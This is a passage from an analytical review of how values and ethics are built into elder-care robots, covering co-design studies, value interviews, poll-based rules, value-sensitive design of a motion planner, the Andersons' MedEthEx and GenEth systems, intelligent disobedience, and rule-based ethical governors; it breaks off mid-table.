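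By the end of the year, participants understood the robot better and were more certain about what they wanted from it. They accepted practical functions, such as reminders and scheduling, more readily than functions that tracked them or shared sensitive information, which they associated with surveillance. In the first interviews, they had especially liked the idea of a robot that monitored body signals or helped with memory, though some had rejected help with medication because the robot might get the details wrong. Some of the early enthusiasm for monitoring seems to have faded once people had a robot at home. They still saw some promise in monitoring body signals at the end, but they now worried about privacy and autonomy.

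It is hard to say how much of this change came from living with the robot. The researchers asked the first set of questions aloud. Participants found this tedious, so in the last interview they sorted cards printed with the functions into "yes", "maybe" and "no". People may seem more certain when they have to put a card on a pile than when they answer aloud. The study also had no comparison group that spent the year without a robot, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the final interviews.

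All 28 participants completed the first four sessions of the year-long study, but only 75% gave the final interview and 64% completed everything. People missed sessions because of travel, poor health, the pandemic or a lack of internet access. Home robots are supposed to help people who are ill or offline, among others, so their absence is a bigger problem than the percentages show.

The researchers also had more control than the word "co-design" implies. They picked the seven jobs from existing robotics research and dropped money management after most participants reacted badly to it in the first interview. Dropping it was considerate, but it left no way to tell whether a year's experience would have changed those reactions. Ostrowski and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to build robots that follow the resulting guidelines and check whether they work.

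### Interviews about values

People give more specific answers when asked about a single errand. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied a planned nursing-home robot that would take residents to their therapy appointments. They divided its work into six tasks: receiving the assignment, finding the resident, reminding her of the appointment, guiding her to the room, keeping in contact on the way and handing her over.

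The 23 participants were five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they said what mattered to them in each task, both as staff do it now and as a robot might do it. They then picked the three most important values for each task from 14 cards, each showing a value's name and definition. Asking about each task separately is useful because priorities can change from one task to the next. The same resident may care most about privacy while the robot is looking for her and about safety once they are walking together.

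The researchers also held two focus groups. One was mainly for staff, and in the other, three residents accompanied by a carer watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the errand.

Zhong and Schmiedel found many values connected with safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy, some of which conflicted. They also highlight two that earlier research had largely neglected, calmness and collaboration. Calmness was on one of the cards, so its prominence may partly reflect the researchers' own list. Collaboration is the more interesting finding because it was not on any of the cards.

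The staff could easily have influenced the results. A contact person at the home recruited many of the participants, and residents who criticised the robot in the focus group had to do so in front of a carer. Only five residents took part, which was fewer than the number of carers.

Even with a perfect sample, the cards people pick show which values matter to them but not what they would give up for each one. A resident might pick both safety and autonomy for the walk to therapy. Her cards would not show the engineer what the robot should do if she turned round halfway and headed back to her room.

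To find out which robot behaviour people accept in a dilemma, researchers have to ask them about the dilemma itself. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues gave carers and medical staff two dilemmas. In one, an older person did not take medicine despite the robot's reminders, and the two groups reached similar decisions. In the other, an older person needed a camera in the bathroom to detect falls but wanted privacy. The medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, whereas the carers thought that watching was part of their duty. The findings informed software that works out the position of a person's joints from the camera images, so that the robot does not have to store the footage. However, the people who answered were those who would do the watching, and someone using the bathroom might object to any camera.

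Most of these studies also took place in a single country. Researchers have begun to compare countries, for instance caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile in 2026, but the differences are easy to misread. Caregivers in one country may be keener on a robot that watches a parent overnight because of their idea of family duty, or because they can't afford a night nurse. If the reason is money, a manufacturer that attributes the difference to culture would set a national default based on what caregivers can afford rather than what they value.

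### Polls turned into behaviour

Poll results can be used to program a robot. The Open Roboethics initiative, which wants the public to help decide how robots behave, surveyed people about a delivery robot that has to share a lift with them. It then implemented the results on a real robot.

Converting survey answers into robot behaviour can be quite simple. Suppose a survey varies whether the delivery is urgent, whether the person waiting uses a wheelchair, and whether the lift has room for both the person and the robot. These three yes-or-no questions give eight situations. For each one, respondents choose whether the robot should get in, wait for the next lift or ask the person. A programmer stores the most popular choice for each situation, and the robot looks up the one that matches what its sensors register.

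Respondents can see which behaviour they are choosing, and anyone can later check whether the robot does what they chose. But such a table grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 situations, far more than anyone would answer questions about. The robot also has to recognise each feature. It may be able to detect a wheelchair, but it can't see that someone has a heart condition and should not take the stairs.

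If a robot stores only the winning answer from a poll, it can't distinguish a choice that 51% of people support from one that 95% support. A programmer could keep the percentages and have the robot ask the person it is serving whenever the vote was close. A wheelchair user's vote also counts no more than anyone else's, even on the rule for wheelchair users. Pollsters can report wheelchair users' answers separately, but someone still has to decide how much extra weight to give them.

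The majority's view may be a reasonable guide to how a robot should behave at a lift, since a bad rule delays somebody by a minute. It is a much weaker guide to whether a robot should tell a patient's daughter that the patient refused a dose.

### From a value to a setting

Most of these methods produce statements such as "the robot should be attentive". The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe developed care-centred value sensitive design to bring such values into the design of care robots. It adapts value sensitive design, a general method for considering human values in technology, and takes its values from the political theorist Joan Tronto. Tronto's elements of good care are attentiveness (noticing a need), responsibility (taking it on), competence (meeting it well) and responsiveness (checking how the person receives the care). Van Wynsberghe particularly stresses reciprocity, the give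 and take between the carer and the person cared for.

Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, summarises her method in six steps:

1. Describe the care practice in detail before there is a robot.
2. Identify the values, roles and responsibilities in it.
3. Describe the robot's abilities and appearance.
4. Analyse the practice again with the robot in it.
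5. Compare the two versions.
6. Recommend changes to the design or to policy.

The comparison can reveal losses that a test of the robot alone would miss. For example, a carer who walks a resident to therapy talks with her and may notice that she has started to limp. If a robot gets her there on time instead, it has done the errand well, but nobody has noticed the limp.

Landuyt's main criticism is that the method skips from describing the robot to judging it, without covering the stage when engineers build it. An engineer at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, the Dutch robotics company where Landuyt was an intern, said the method gave limited guidance for day-to-day development. The project lead said the team left this kind of checking until the last moment because they had no structure for doing it earlier.

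To fill the gap, Landuyt uses a hierarchy from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. It breaks a value down into norms for a particular situation, and each norm into requirements specific enough to build. For a robot that meets people in a corridor, the result looks roughly like this:

| Value | Norm in the corridor | Requirement for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | People can tell early where the robot is going | It turns before it moves sideways |
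| Attentiveness | The robot treats people differently from objects | A path costs more the closer it comes to a person |
| Justice | The burden of giving way is shared fairly | Hospitals and care homes can load different settings |

If the robot turns before passing a resident with a walking frame, she can see which side it will pass on. An engineer can make this requirement measurable by specifying how far the robot must turn and how many seconds before it passes her. If she asks why the robot turns first, a nurse can follow the row back to the value and explain. The nurse can also object to a step without being able to read the code.

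Each step involves a disputable judgment, and Landuyt's interviews show how widely these judgments can differ. One engineer called attentiveness "a trigger", such as an alarm when a sensor registers that a patient has left the bed. A carer wanted contact with a robot to feel like moving together. On reciprocity, a nurse preferred care "with the coffee included", which an engineer considered nice to have but secondary. A robot that turns before it moves fits the engineer's idea of responsiveness better than the carer's, because a resident can know exactly where the robot is going and still feel that it ignored her.

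The thesis reports 19 interviewees at this stage, including engineers and caregivers, but the material is uneven. Landuyt held formal interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with four engineers. For the care side, Landuyt watched interviews that project partners conducted and occasionally questioned nurses and therapists while the robot was in the building.

### The numbers inside a motion planner

The robot in the Delft project was TIAGo, a wheeled machine with arms, in the role of a hospital porter. Its motion planner, the software that decides where it drives next, tries out 250 possible paths every 0.05 seconds, each reaching three seconds ahead. It gives every path a cost and favours the cheap ones:

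*J* = *w*<sub>goal</sub> *C*<sub>goal</sub> + *w*<sub>safe</sub> *C*<sub>obstacle</sub> + *w*<sub>social</sub> *C*<sub>momentum</sub>

*J* is the total penalty for a path. The three *C* terms measure how badly the path does at reaching the destination, avoiding obstacles and making the robot's intentions clear to people it passes. The weights, *w*, set how much each term counts. If engineers raise the social weight, the robot will take a longer route when that makes its intentions clearer.

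The social term comes from existing research on "social momentum". The planner combines the positions and velocities of the robot and a person into a number that is positive if they are set to pass on one side and negative if on the other. The penalty for a path stays low while the sign stays the same, but jumps if the robot switches sides partway and the sign flips. This makes it less likely that the robot and the person will keep stepping the same way, as two people sometimes do in a corridor.

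Landuyt found the weights in code inherited from an earlier project. A path that kept to one side earned a reward with a factor of 11, a path that switched sides incurred a fixed penalty of 10, and the goal term had a weight of 2. No carer or resident helped choose these numbers. The care values influenced which planner Landuyt selected and how the robot was allowed to move, but they did not produce the weights.

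Whether the robot gave way to a resident depended on a constant in the source code, which staff could not see and nobody could change without editing the program. Landuyt concludes from the ratio of two constants, 11 to 2, that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency. The ratio does not really support this, because the 11 multiplies a measure of momentum and the 2 multiplies a measure of progress towards the goal, and these have different units.

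One change did follow directly from the value hierarchy. TIAGo can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but makes its next move hard to predict. Landuyt therefore made it turn before moving in a new direction, and limited its speed to 0.4 metres per second.

### How twenty people judged the same robot

Landuyt then compared this planner with Nav2, a standard navigation package that was more likely to stop and wait when a person blocked the robot's way. Twenty people, including care workers, support staff, managers and engineers, watched videos of both in three simulated scenes: a busy corridor, a narrow passage with a wheelchair user, and a nurse rushing to an emergency.

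The measurements already showed that a robot's movement can be considerate in one way but not in another. In the busy corridor and the narrow passage, the social planner moved far more smoothly than Nav2. Its typical jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, was 3 to 4 metres per second cubed, against 12 to 14 for Nav2. But it frequently came within 0.45 metres of people, which Landuyt had defined as an intrusion into their intimate space.

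According to Landuyt, evaluators in hospitals and care homes judged the same robot behaviour in opposite ways. Hospital evaluators liked that Nav2 kept to its lane and often found the social planner erratic. Care home evaluators saw a lack of reciprocity when Nav2 stopped and waited, and they saw the social planner's swerve as attention to the resident.

The evaluators also had to say which planner they would install, but these choices support the conclusion much less clearly. The thesis lists individual choices for 16 people, and the table shows how many of them preferred the social planner.

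| Scene | Care homes (7 people) | Hospitals (6 people) | Clinics and disability care (3 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy corridor | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow passage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergency | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Most care home evaluators chose Nav2 in both everyday scenes. Four more of the twenty evaluators might have come from care homes. If they all did and preferred the social planner, that could reverse the result for the busy corridor but not for the narrow passage, where the social planner would have only 5 of 11 votes. The scene made a much bigger difference than the institution, since almost everyone switched to the social planner for the emergency. It is still plausible that the setting changes how people see a robot, but the evidence here is mainly what evaluators said about the videos.

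The comparison had other weaknesses, most of which Landuyt acknowledges. Nav2 is a mature product that plans around walls, while the social planner had trouble with them. Some of the hospital evaluators' complaints may therefore have been about unfinished software. The simulated people followed fixed paths and never stepped aside, although real people usually do. Two of the six hospital votes came from robotics engineers, and only one of the 16 listed evaluators was a patient.

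Landuyt nevertheless recommends separate settings for hospitals and care homes. In a hospital the robot should stay in its lane and maintain its speed, while in a care home it should slow down and give way. The details are not ready to be programmed into a robot. One version of the guidelines gives the hospital robot a small safety margin around obstacles and the care home robot a large one, but another passage reverses them. The hospital robot should also average more than 0.8 metres per second, twice the limit that Landuyt set for the social planner.

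A more promising proposal is to replace the weights fixed in the code with a slider between urgency and comfort, which care staff could adjust while the robot is running. Staff could then correct a bad default the day they noticed it. However, the decision would be theirs, and they have their own reasons to prefer a fast robot. Before anyone chooses a setting, a care home could have residents walk past the robot at several slider positions and ask which they prefer.

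## Medical ethics learned from cases judged by experts

An engineer can ask ethicists how a robot should behave instead of polling the public. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have pursued this idea since the mid-2000s. They give a computer a handful of dilemmas that ethicists have judged, and the computer works out a rule that fits the judgments. Their first programs only gave advice, but by 2018 they had a small robot that used such a rule to choose its actions.

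*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early program called Jeremy, which did the "moral arithmetic" of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and learned nothing. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely this was. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added up the products for each action and recommended the action with the highest total. The researchers moved on from this approach because an action that violates one person's rights can get the highest total if other people gain enough.

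Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who had argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross told his readers to use their intuition when duties conflict. The researchers objected that people could then justify whatever they liked by declaring the convenient duty the weightiest. They wanted a procedure for resolving these conflicts, and looked for one in medicine because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed with one another more than other ethicists did.

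The result was MedEthEx, a program for health professionals whose competent adult patient has refused a treatment. The professional can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx uses the four principles of medical ethics except justice.

### Turning a refusal into numbers

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, set out the general scheme, which has five parts:

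- **Feature**: something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm, with an integer for how far it is present or absent.
- **Duty**: an obligation to raise or lower a feature. Harm comes with a duty to lower it, and respect for autonomy with a duty to raise it.
- **Action**: a list of integers, one for each duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, a negative number that it violates it.
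- **Case**: the difference between two actions, which the program gets by subtracting the worse action's integers from the better one's.
- **Principle**: a rule, learned from the cases, for deciding which of two actions is preferable.

MedEthEx gives each action three integer scores, for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. An action scores +2 for avoiding harm if it will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 if it will probably let severe harm happen. The scale for doing good works the same way but measures improvement in the patient's quality of life. Trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes that the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous decision requires enough understanding and enough freedom from outside pressure and from inner constraints such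 as pain or irrational fear.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. Trying again to persuade him scores (+2, +2, −1), and accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, +2). The ethicists judge that the professional should accept, because the patient is competent and the decision concerns his own body. Subtracting the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting gives (−4, −4, +3).

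MedEthEx learned from this case and three others:

| Refused treatment | Reason for refusing | Right action | Harm, good, autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection | Religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Medicine that eases some symptoms of a virus | False rumours about its safety | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | Belief, against the evidence, that he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
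| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth | Depression and resignation | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The judgments came from the work of two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist.

### What the program learned

A learned principle is a list of clauses, and action A is preferable to action B if at least one clause holds. Each clause sets a minimum for every duty. If Δ*d* is A's value for a duty minus B's, a clause has the form:

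Δ*d*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *v*<sub>1</sub> and Δ*d*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *v*<sub>2</sub> and … and Δ*d*<sub>m</sub> ≥ *v*<sub>m</sub>

MedEthEx learned four clauses. Leaving out minimums so low that they exclude nothing, A is preferable to B if:

1. autonomy ≥ 3, or
2. harm ≥ −1 and good ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1, or
3. harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2, or
4. good ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2.

In this dilemma, the clauses imply that the professional should accept every fully autonomous refusal. If the refusal is not fully autonomous, she should try again when the patient would otherwise suffer some harm or miss a large benefit. She should accept the refusal in 11 of the dilemma's 18 possible combinations of values and try again in the other seven.

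The program found the clauses by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit examples. The rules must cover every right answer and no wrong ones. Each judged case also supplies a wrong answer, the same pair of actions in reverse order. For example, the reverse of the antibiotic case is (+4, +4, −3).

GenEth, the later and more general program, starts with every minimum as low as it can go, so the first clause covers every answer. It then raises the minimums until the clause excludes all the wrong answers. In the MedEthEx cases, the first clause can cover the antibiotic case only if its minimums for harm and good stay at −4, so only the minimum for autonomy can rise. The reversed chemotherapy and surgery cases both have +2 for autonomy, so the minimum has to reach +3 to exclude them. This also excludes the virus case, which has +2 as well,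 so the program starts a second clause. It continues until every right answer is covered by at least one clause.

### Why not simply weigh the duties?

Anderson and Anderson reject the easier method of giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results, as the motion planner in the previous section does with its costs. They say fixed weights can't capture how the duties interact. Two of the four cases are enough to prove that no fixed positive weights fit all four. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be the weights for harm, good and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*g* − 2*a* to be positive, so *h* + *g* must be larger than *a*. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be larger than 4(*h* + *g*), so *a* must be larger than *h* + *g*.

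However, the proof depends on the scoring scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 2 for harm, 1 for good and 1.5 for autonomy would give the same answers as the clauses in all 18 cases. A better reason for preferring clauses is that people can read them. If a nurse asks why the program recommended trying again, it can display the clause it used and the case that clause was learned from. She can then judge whether her patient resembles the man who denied that he had cancer.

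### Leave her alone, remind her or call somebody

The Andersons next used the same three duties in a medication reminder called EthEl. An overseer, such as a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours each effect would take. As time passes, the system raises the value of reminding the patient and lowers the value of staying silent. It issues a reminder when the principle makes that the preferable action. If the patient ignores the reminder, the system contacts the overseer once doing so becomes preferable. In Scientific American, the Andersons describe a robot that uses this method to decide how often to remind a patient.

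The design has a clear advantage over a fixed interval, because the robot can wait hours before speaking up about a mild painkiller but speak up quickly about insulin. However, it adds a third option to the two that MedEthEx compared. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz score notifying an overseer at −2 for autonomy. The table combines that score with the autonomy values from MedEthEx. The values for harm and good are illustrative, as is applying MedEthEx's four clauses to a choice between three actions.

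| Situation | Leave her alone | Remind her again | Notify a clinician | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild painkiller; she understands the choice | 0, −1, +2 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, +1, −2 | Leave her alone |
| Heart tablet; she thinks she has already taken it | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, −2 | Remind her |
| Insulin; she is confused and has ignored two reminders | −2, −2, +1 | −2, −2, −1 | +2, +2, −2 | Leave her alone |

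The first two results are sensible, but the third could kill her. Leaving her alone scores 3 points higher on autonomy than notifying a clinician, which satisfies the first clause. In MedEthEx, a gap of 3 could only mean that the patient had made a fully autonomous decision. Here it arises because calling the clinician is more intrusive than a reminder.

The Andersons did not reuse the clauses like this, and GenEth learned a separate principle for medication reminding. GenEth can also catch the mistake if an ethicist enters the insulin case and marks notifying as right. Leaving the woman alone differs from notifying by (−4, −4, +3), the same values as in the antibiotic case, where leaving the patient alone was right, so GenEth detects a contradiction. If both judgments are correct, the ethicist must either add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider range of values for an existing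 one.

The ethicist might add a duty to honour an informed refusal, which the religious patient has made but the confused woman has not. The program could then learn to call a nurse about the insulin and leave the religious patient alone. She would also need to enter cases in which a reminder would work as well as a call, so that the robot learns to try the reminder first.

### A robot with seven duties

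*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a physical robot that choose their actions in this way. The physical robot was NAO, the small humanoid that some of the Paris professionals had also used. It could charge its battery, look for a task, engage with the patient, remind her, warn her or notify an overseer. It tracked ten facts, including whether its battery was low, whether it was time for medicine and whether the patient had refused a dose or ignored a warning.

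The software uses these facts to calculate how far each action would satisfy or violate seven duties: keep commitments, stay ready for work, avoid harm, do good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect her autonomy and prevent her from staying immobile. It ranks the actions with the learned principle and carries out the best one, repeating the calculation roughly ten times a second. In one example from the slides by Anderson and colleagues, reminding the patient scores +1 for keeping commitments, every other action scores −1, and the robot reminds her.

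Actions can be ranked only if the preferences between them are not circular, and a principle learned from pairs of actions does not guarantee this. Under MedEthEx's clauses for the heart tablet, reminding ranks above leaving the patient alone, leaving her alone ranks above notifying, and notifying ties with reminding. Reminding is still the best choice because no other action clearly beats it. With six actions and seven duties, an engineer would need to check for circular preferences before using the robot with patients.

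The seven duties do not include privacy, although the robot watches the patient and may report what she does. Respect for autonomy covers part of this, since notifying someone subtracts 2 points. But the score would be the same whether the robot notified her doctor, her daughter or the company that sold it.

### Five ethicists and 28 dilemmas

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth in four domains: medication reminding, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their "Ethical Turing Test" compared the system's answers to 28 multiple-choice dilemmas with those of five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers (88%).

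One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so they agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. The program is bound to reproduce those answers, so on these questions the test only showed whether other ethicists shared the original judgments. Only about 11 questions tested whether the learned principles worked in new cases. The Andersons expected to raise the score by rewording questions to make the ethical features clearer. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also show the ethicists which features to consider.

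The Andersons attach more importance to the majority agreement with the system on every dilemma, which they regard as evidence of a consensus among the ethicists. Some of these majorities were narrow. The 17 disagreements were spread over 11 dilemmas, with never more than two on one dilemma, so six dilemmas must have had two dissenters each. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the other four ethicists were split two against two on those six.

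The experts disagreed most about asking patients to reconsider a refused treatment, the kind of dilemma MedEthEx began with. Anderson and Anderson reply that nobody is likely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains. Their first point is reasonable for chemotherapy, but a robot that reminds a patient a third time after she has said no is also trying to change her mind about treatment, even if its makers classify this as medication reminding.

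### Should machines act only where ethicists agree?

The Andersons hold that a machine should not make a decision on which ethicists disagree. They also think people agree more readily about how machines should treat them than about how they should treat one another. The ACCOMPANY focus groups give the second claim some support, since every group leaned towards having the robot call for help after a fall. But the carers and medical staff in an earlier study disagreed about whether a robot should keep filming in a bathroom.

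The rule would prevent a manufacturer from building one side of an unresolved moral dispute into thousands of machines. It is harder to follow at the bedside, because even if ethicists are divided over a third reminder, the robot has to either give it or stay silent, and somebody has to choose the default. MedEthEx could leave a disputed decision to the professional using it, but a robot alone with a patient would have to notify someone, which is the most intrusive of its options. A care home that adopts the rule should therefore decide in advance who will respond to these notifications, including at night, and tell the patients.

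Agreement among ethicists may also depend on how the case is described. In the virus case, the medicine would only relieve some symptoms. MedEthEx counts refusing it as a small lost benefit and no harm, and recommends accepting the refusal. A doctor could equally count several days of untreated symptoms as some harm. The case would then have the same numbers as the chemotherapy case, and the recommendation would change to trying again. Two doctors who accept the whole principle could therefore get opposite advice about the same patient.

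Much therefore depends on who sets the integers. In MedEthEx, the health professional sets them by answering the program's questions. In EthEl, the values for harm and good come mainly from the overseer. On the NAO robot, software derives the values from sensor readings and from what the overseer has said about the patient. A camera can register that a patient has pushed a tablet away, but the right response depends on her reasons, which are much harder to detect.

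MedEthEx also requires a yes or no on whether a patient's decision is fully autonomous. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment. Many of them will understand one medicine but not another, or understand it in the morning but not in the evening. An overseer who sets the value once, when the robot arrives, will sometimes treat a fully autonomous decision as not fully autonomous, and sometimes the reverse.

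### Letting patients judge the cases

Experts, not patients, judged the cases that trained MedEthEx. The system scores dying a few months sooner as some harm and some lost benefit, and living with a disfiguring growth as a large lost benefit. Someone with a few months to live might well consider the earlier death the greater loss. The experts may be right about which action is best and still misjudge how much is at stake for the patient.

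Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, makes three objections to the Andersons' approach. She doubts that ethics has experts in the way medicine does, and argues that moral decisions need to be justified in terms of the interests of the people they affect. She considers the three duties too coarse, because they leave out dignity and privacy and don't separate physical health from mental well-being. She also finds the learned rules rigid, because the system applies them to everyone regardless of their individual values.

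The second objection is weaker against GenEth than against the earlier systems, because an ethicist can add any feature a case requires. The NAO robot already had seven duties. But experts still decide what to add, and none of the seven is a duty to respect dignity or privacy.

Misselhorn proposes that a care robot should learn the values of the person it looks after. Researchers would first interview older people about which values matter in care, and discuss the results with them to detect preferences that poverty or low self-esteem has distorted. They would then write scenarios in which the values conflict, for example how soon the robot should step in when its owner has not moved for a while. Each new owner would choose between options in these scenarios, and the robot would infer how she ranks the values. She could later correct its decisions, and it would keep adjusting.

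This suits a person who lives alone, can decide for herself and wants to be left in peace. Misselhorn limits the proposal to such people, excluding care homes and owners with cognitive impairments. She also warns against using the method for machines such as self-driving cars, whose decisions affect many people besides the owner. These limits exclude many of the patients whose refusals are hardest to interpret. A robot that has learned to leave its owner alone may also keep doing so after she starts forgetting her tablets.

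Patients could also take part using the existing software, because GenEth's learning method does not require the judges to be ethicists. A care home could ask residents, nurses and a pharmacist to judge the same twenty refusals. Where residents and professionals reached opposite verdicts, the program would report a contradiction and prompt them for a feature that distinguished their cases. Sometimes this would reveal a consideration that one group had missed. If the groups instead valued the same thing differently, no feature would resolve the contradiction, and the home would have to decide whose judgment counted. Robohub, a robotics website, took a small step in this direction when it asked readers what a robot should do about Annie, an older woman who lives at home and refuses her medicine. Its researchers wanted to hear from potential users because academics, engineers and lawmakers dominate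 the debate, but readers of a robotics website are not typical of those users.

Experts have remained central to later work. In the *METHAD* project at the Technical University of Munich, Meier, Hein and colleagues developed an algorithm that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. According to IEAI's project page, the team aimed to support doctors and tried several learning methods, including one that infers a person's goals from her choices. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) drew up a list of values for social robots from the research literature and had two focus groups of technology ethicists validate it.

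### A bag that may contain cigarettes

The Roboethics Challenge at ICRA 2023, a large robotics conference, concerned care-home robots that receive questionable requests. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, proposed a way to decide when a robot should refuse. In their scenario, a resident named Mohammed has breathing problems and depression and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes, from another room.

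The team borrowed the idea of intelligent disobedience from guide dogs, which learn to ignore a command that would lead their handler into danger. The robot goes through five steps:

1. It starts from fixed objectives, in this case Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. It works out what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. It infers how he means to do it. The robot offers chewing gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
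4. It checks the plan against the fixed objectives and finds a conflict, because smoking could damage his lungs.
5. It looks for a way out. It declines to fetch the bag, gives a reason and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

The robot would adapt its answer to the person. It might tell a visitor who made the same request only that the home does not allow smoking. Because Mohammed has depression, it would refuse him more gently and offer alternatives.

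The Andersons' programs start from known facts about each action and calculate which action is best. Paster and colleagues focus on an earlier problem, finding out what the person is trying to do. They admit that their framework contains no ethical content of its own, so designers still have to decide when a robot should disobey. They also acknowledge that it assumes Mohammed puts his health first, when he may prefer to smoke, and that it gives no guidance when several people have conflicting wishes. The inference could also be wrong, since the bag might contain a phone that he wants to use to distract himself. They suggest testing the idea in a simulation and then in a game in which one person plays the resident and another the robot.

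MedEthEx would treat Mohammed differently. It would recommend accepting his wish to smoke if that wish were fully autonomous. If depression had clouded his judgment, the program might recommend trying again to dissuade him, but it has no option for overriding him. But a robot that will not fetch the bag overrides him if he cannot walk to the next room himself. As described, neither approach covers the other residents, whose exposure to the smoke is the best reason for the ban.

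A man who asks for his own bag has not broken the ban on smoking in the home. A good nurse would probably bring it to him, mention the rule and ask how he was feeling. If he then lit a cigarette, she could step in, and she would have much better evidence for doing so than his lack of interest in chewing gum.

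## Professional norms written as rules with exceptions

A nurse who brings Mohammed his bag follows a rule with an exception: give residents what belongs to them, unless they are about to smoke indoors. A program could infer this rule from judged cases, as the Andersons' systems do, or a care home could simply write it down. Several research groups have written norms from law, ethics and professional practice as explicit rules, then built software that makes a robot follow them.

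### A governor between patient and caregiver

Parkinson's disease can leave a person's face almost blank. Caregivers may misread what the patient feels, which harms the relationship. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015), Shim and Arkin proposed a robot that watches the patient and caregiver together and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk.

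Its central component, the governor, came from Arkin's earlier work on military robots, where it permitted a robot to fire only if international humanitarian law allowed the shot. That governor controlled only one action, but a therapy robot needs different responses to different problems, so Shim and Arkin replaced its constraints with six if-then rules. Four prohibit the patient from yelling, swearing, interrupting or withdrawing into silence. The other two require the patient to stay until the session ends and everyone to stay safe.

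Each rule has a condition that the robot can check with its sensors. For yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes. The rule fires if the patient's voice later stays a set margin above that level for a set time. If several rules fire at once, safety comes first. The robot then responds with a sentence and a gesture, such as suggesting that the patient calm down and turning its head toward them. It stops using responses that have already failed.

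Shim and Arkin took the rules from clinical manuals, which did not always fit people with Parkinson's. Their main source on anger was a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse. One rule treats silence as reluctance to take part, although Parkinson's itself often makes speech quieter. One expert in Parkinson's and occupational therapy reviewed the rules and asked for changes, including that the robot not blame patients.

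The plan was to show the robot to focus groups of patients and caregivers. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, summarises the later evaluation, in which people aged 60 or older watched recorded interventions and were interviewed. It gives no diagnosis for them. According to the review *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), they saw four acted scenes with a NAO robot and found the safety intervention the most appropriate. The review also notes that the robot always addressed the patient rather than the caregiver, and it calls for a subtler robot that leaves it to the caregiver to put things right.

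That imbalance is built into the rules. Five of the six concern only what the patient does, and none applies when the caregiver yells. Rules drawn from manuals that teach professionals to handle difficult patients will naturally turn out this way, even in a project meant to protect patients' dignity. People with Parkinson's had taken part in related work, but on a different question. In *Reactions of People with Parkinson's Disease to a Robot Interviewer*, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2014) asked them about robots in their treatment after they had discussed their health with a robot and with a human. Pettinati and Arkin, in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, later shifted the focus to problems in the relationship, including caregivers who stigmatise patients.

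### From a principle to something a robot can sense

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are a more general method, with a more open way of choosing the rules. Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a procedure for writing such rules in 2022, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) extends it into a five-stage process.

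| Stage | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | List what the robot can sense and do | Developers, and in the example below also potential users and their carers |
| 2. Rules | Choose principles, find an observable stand-in for each, write the rules | Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users |
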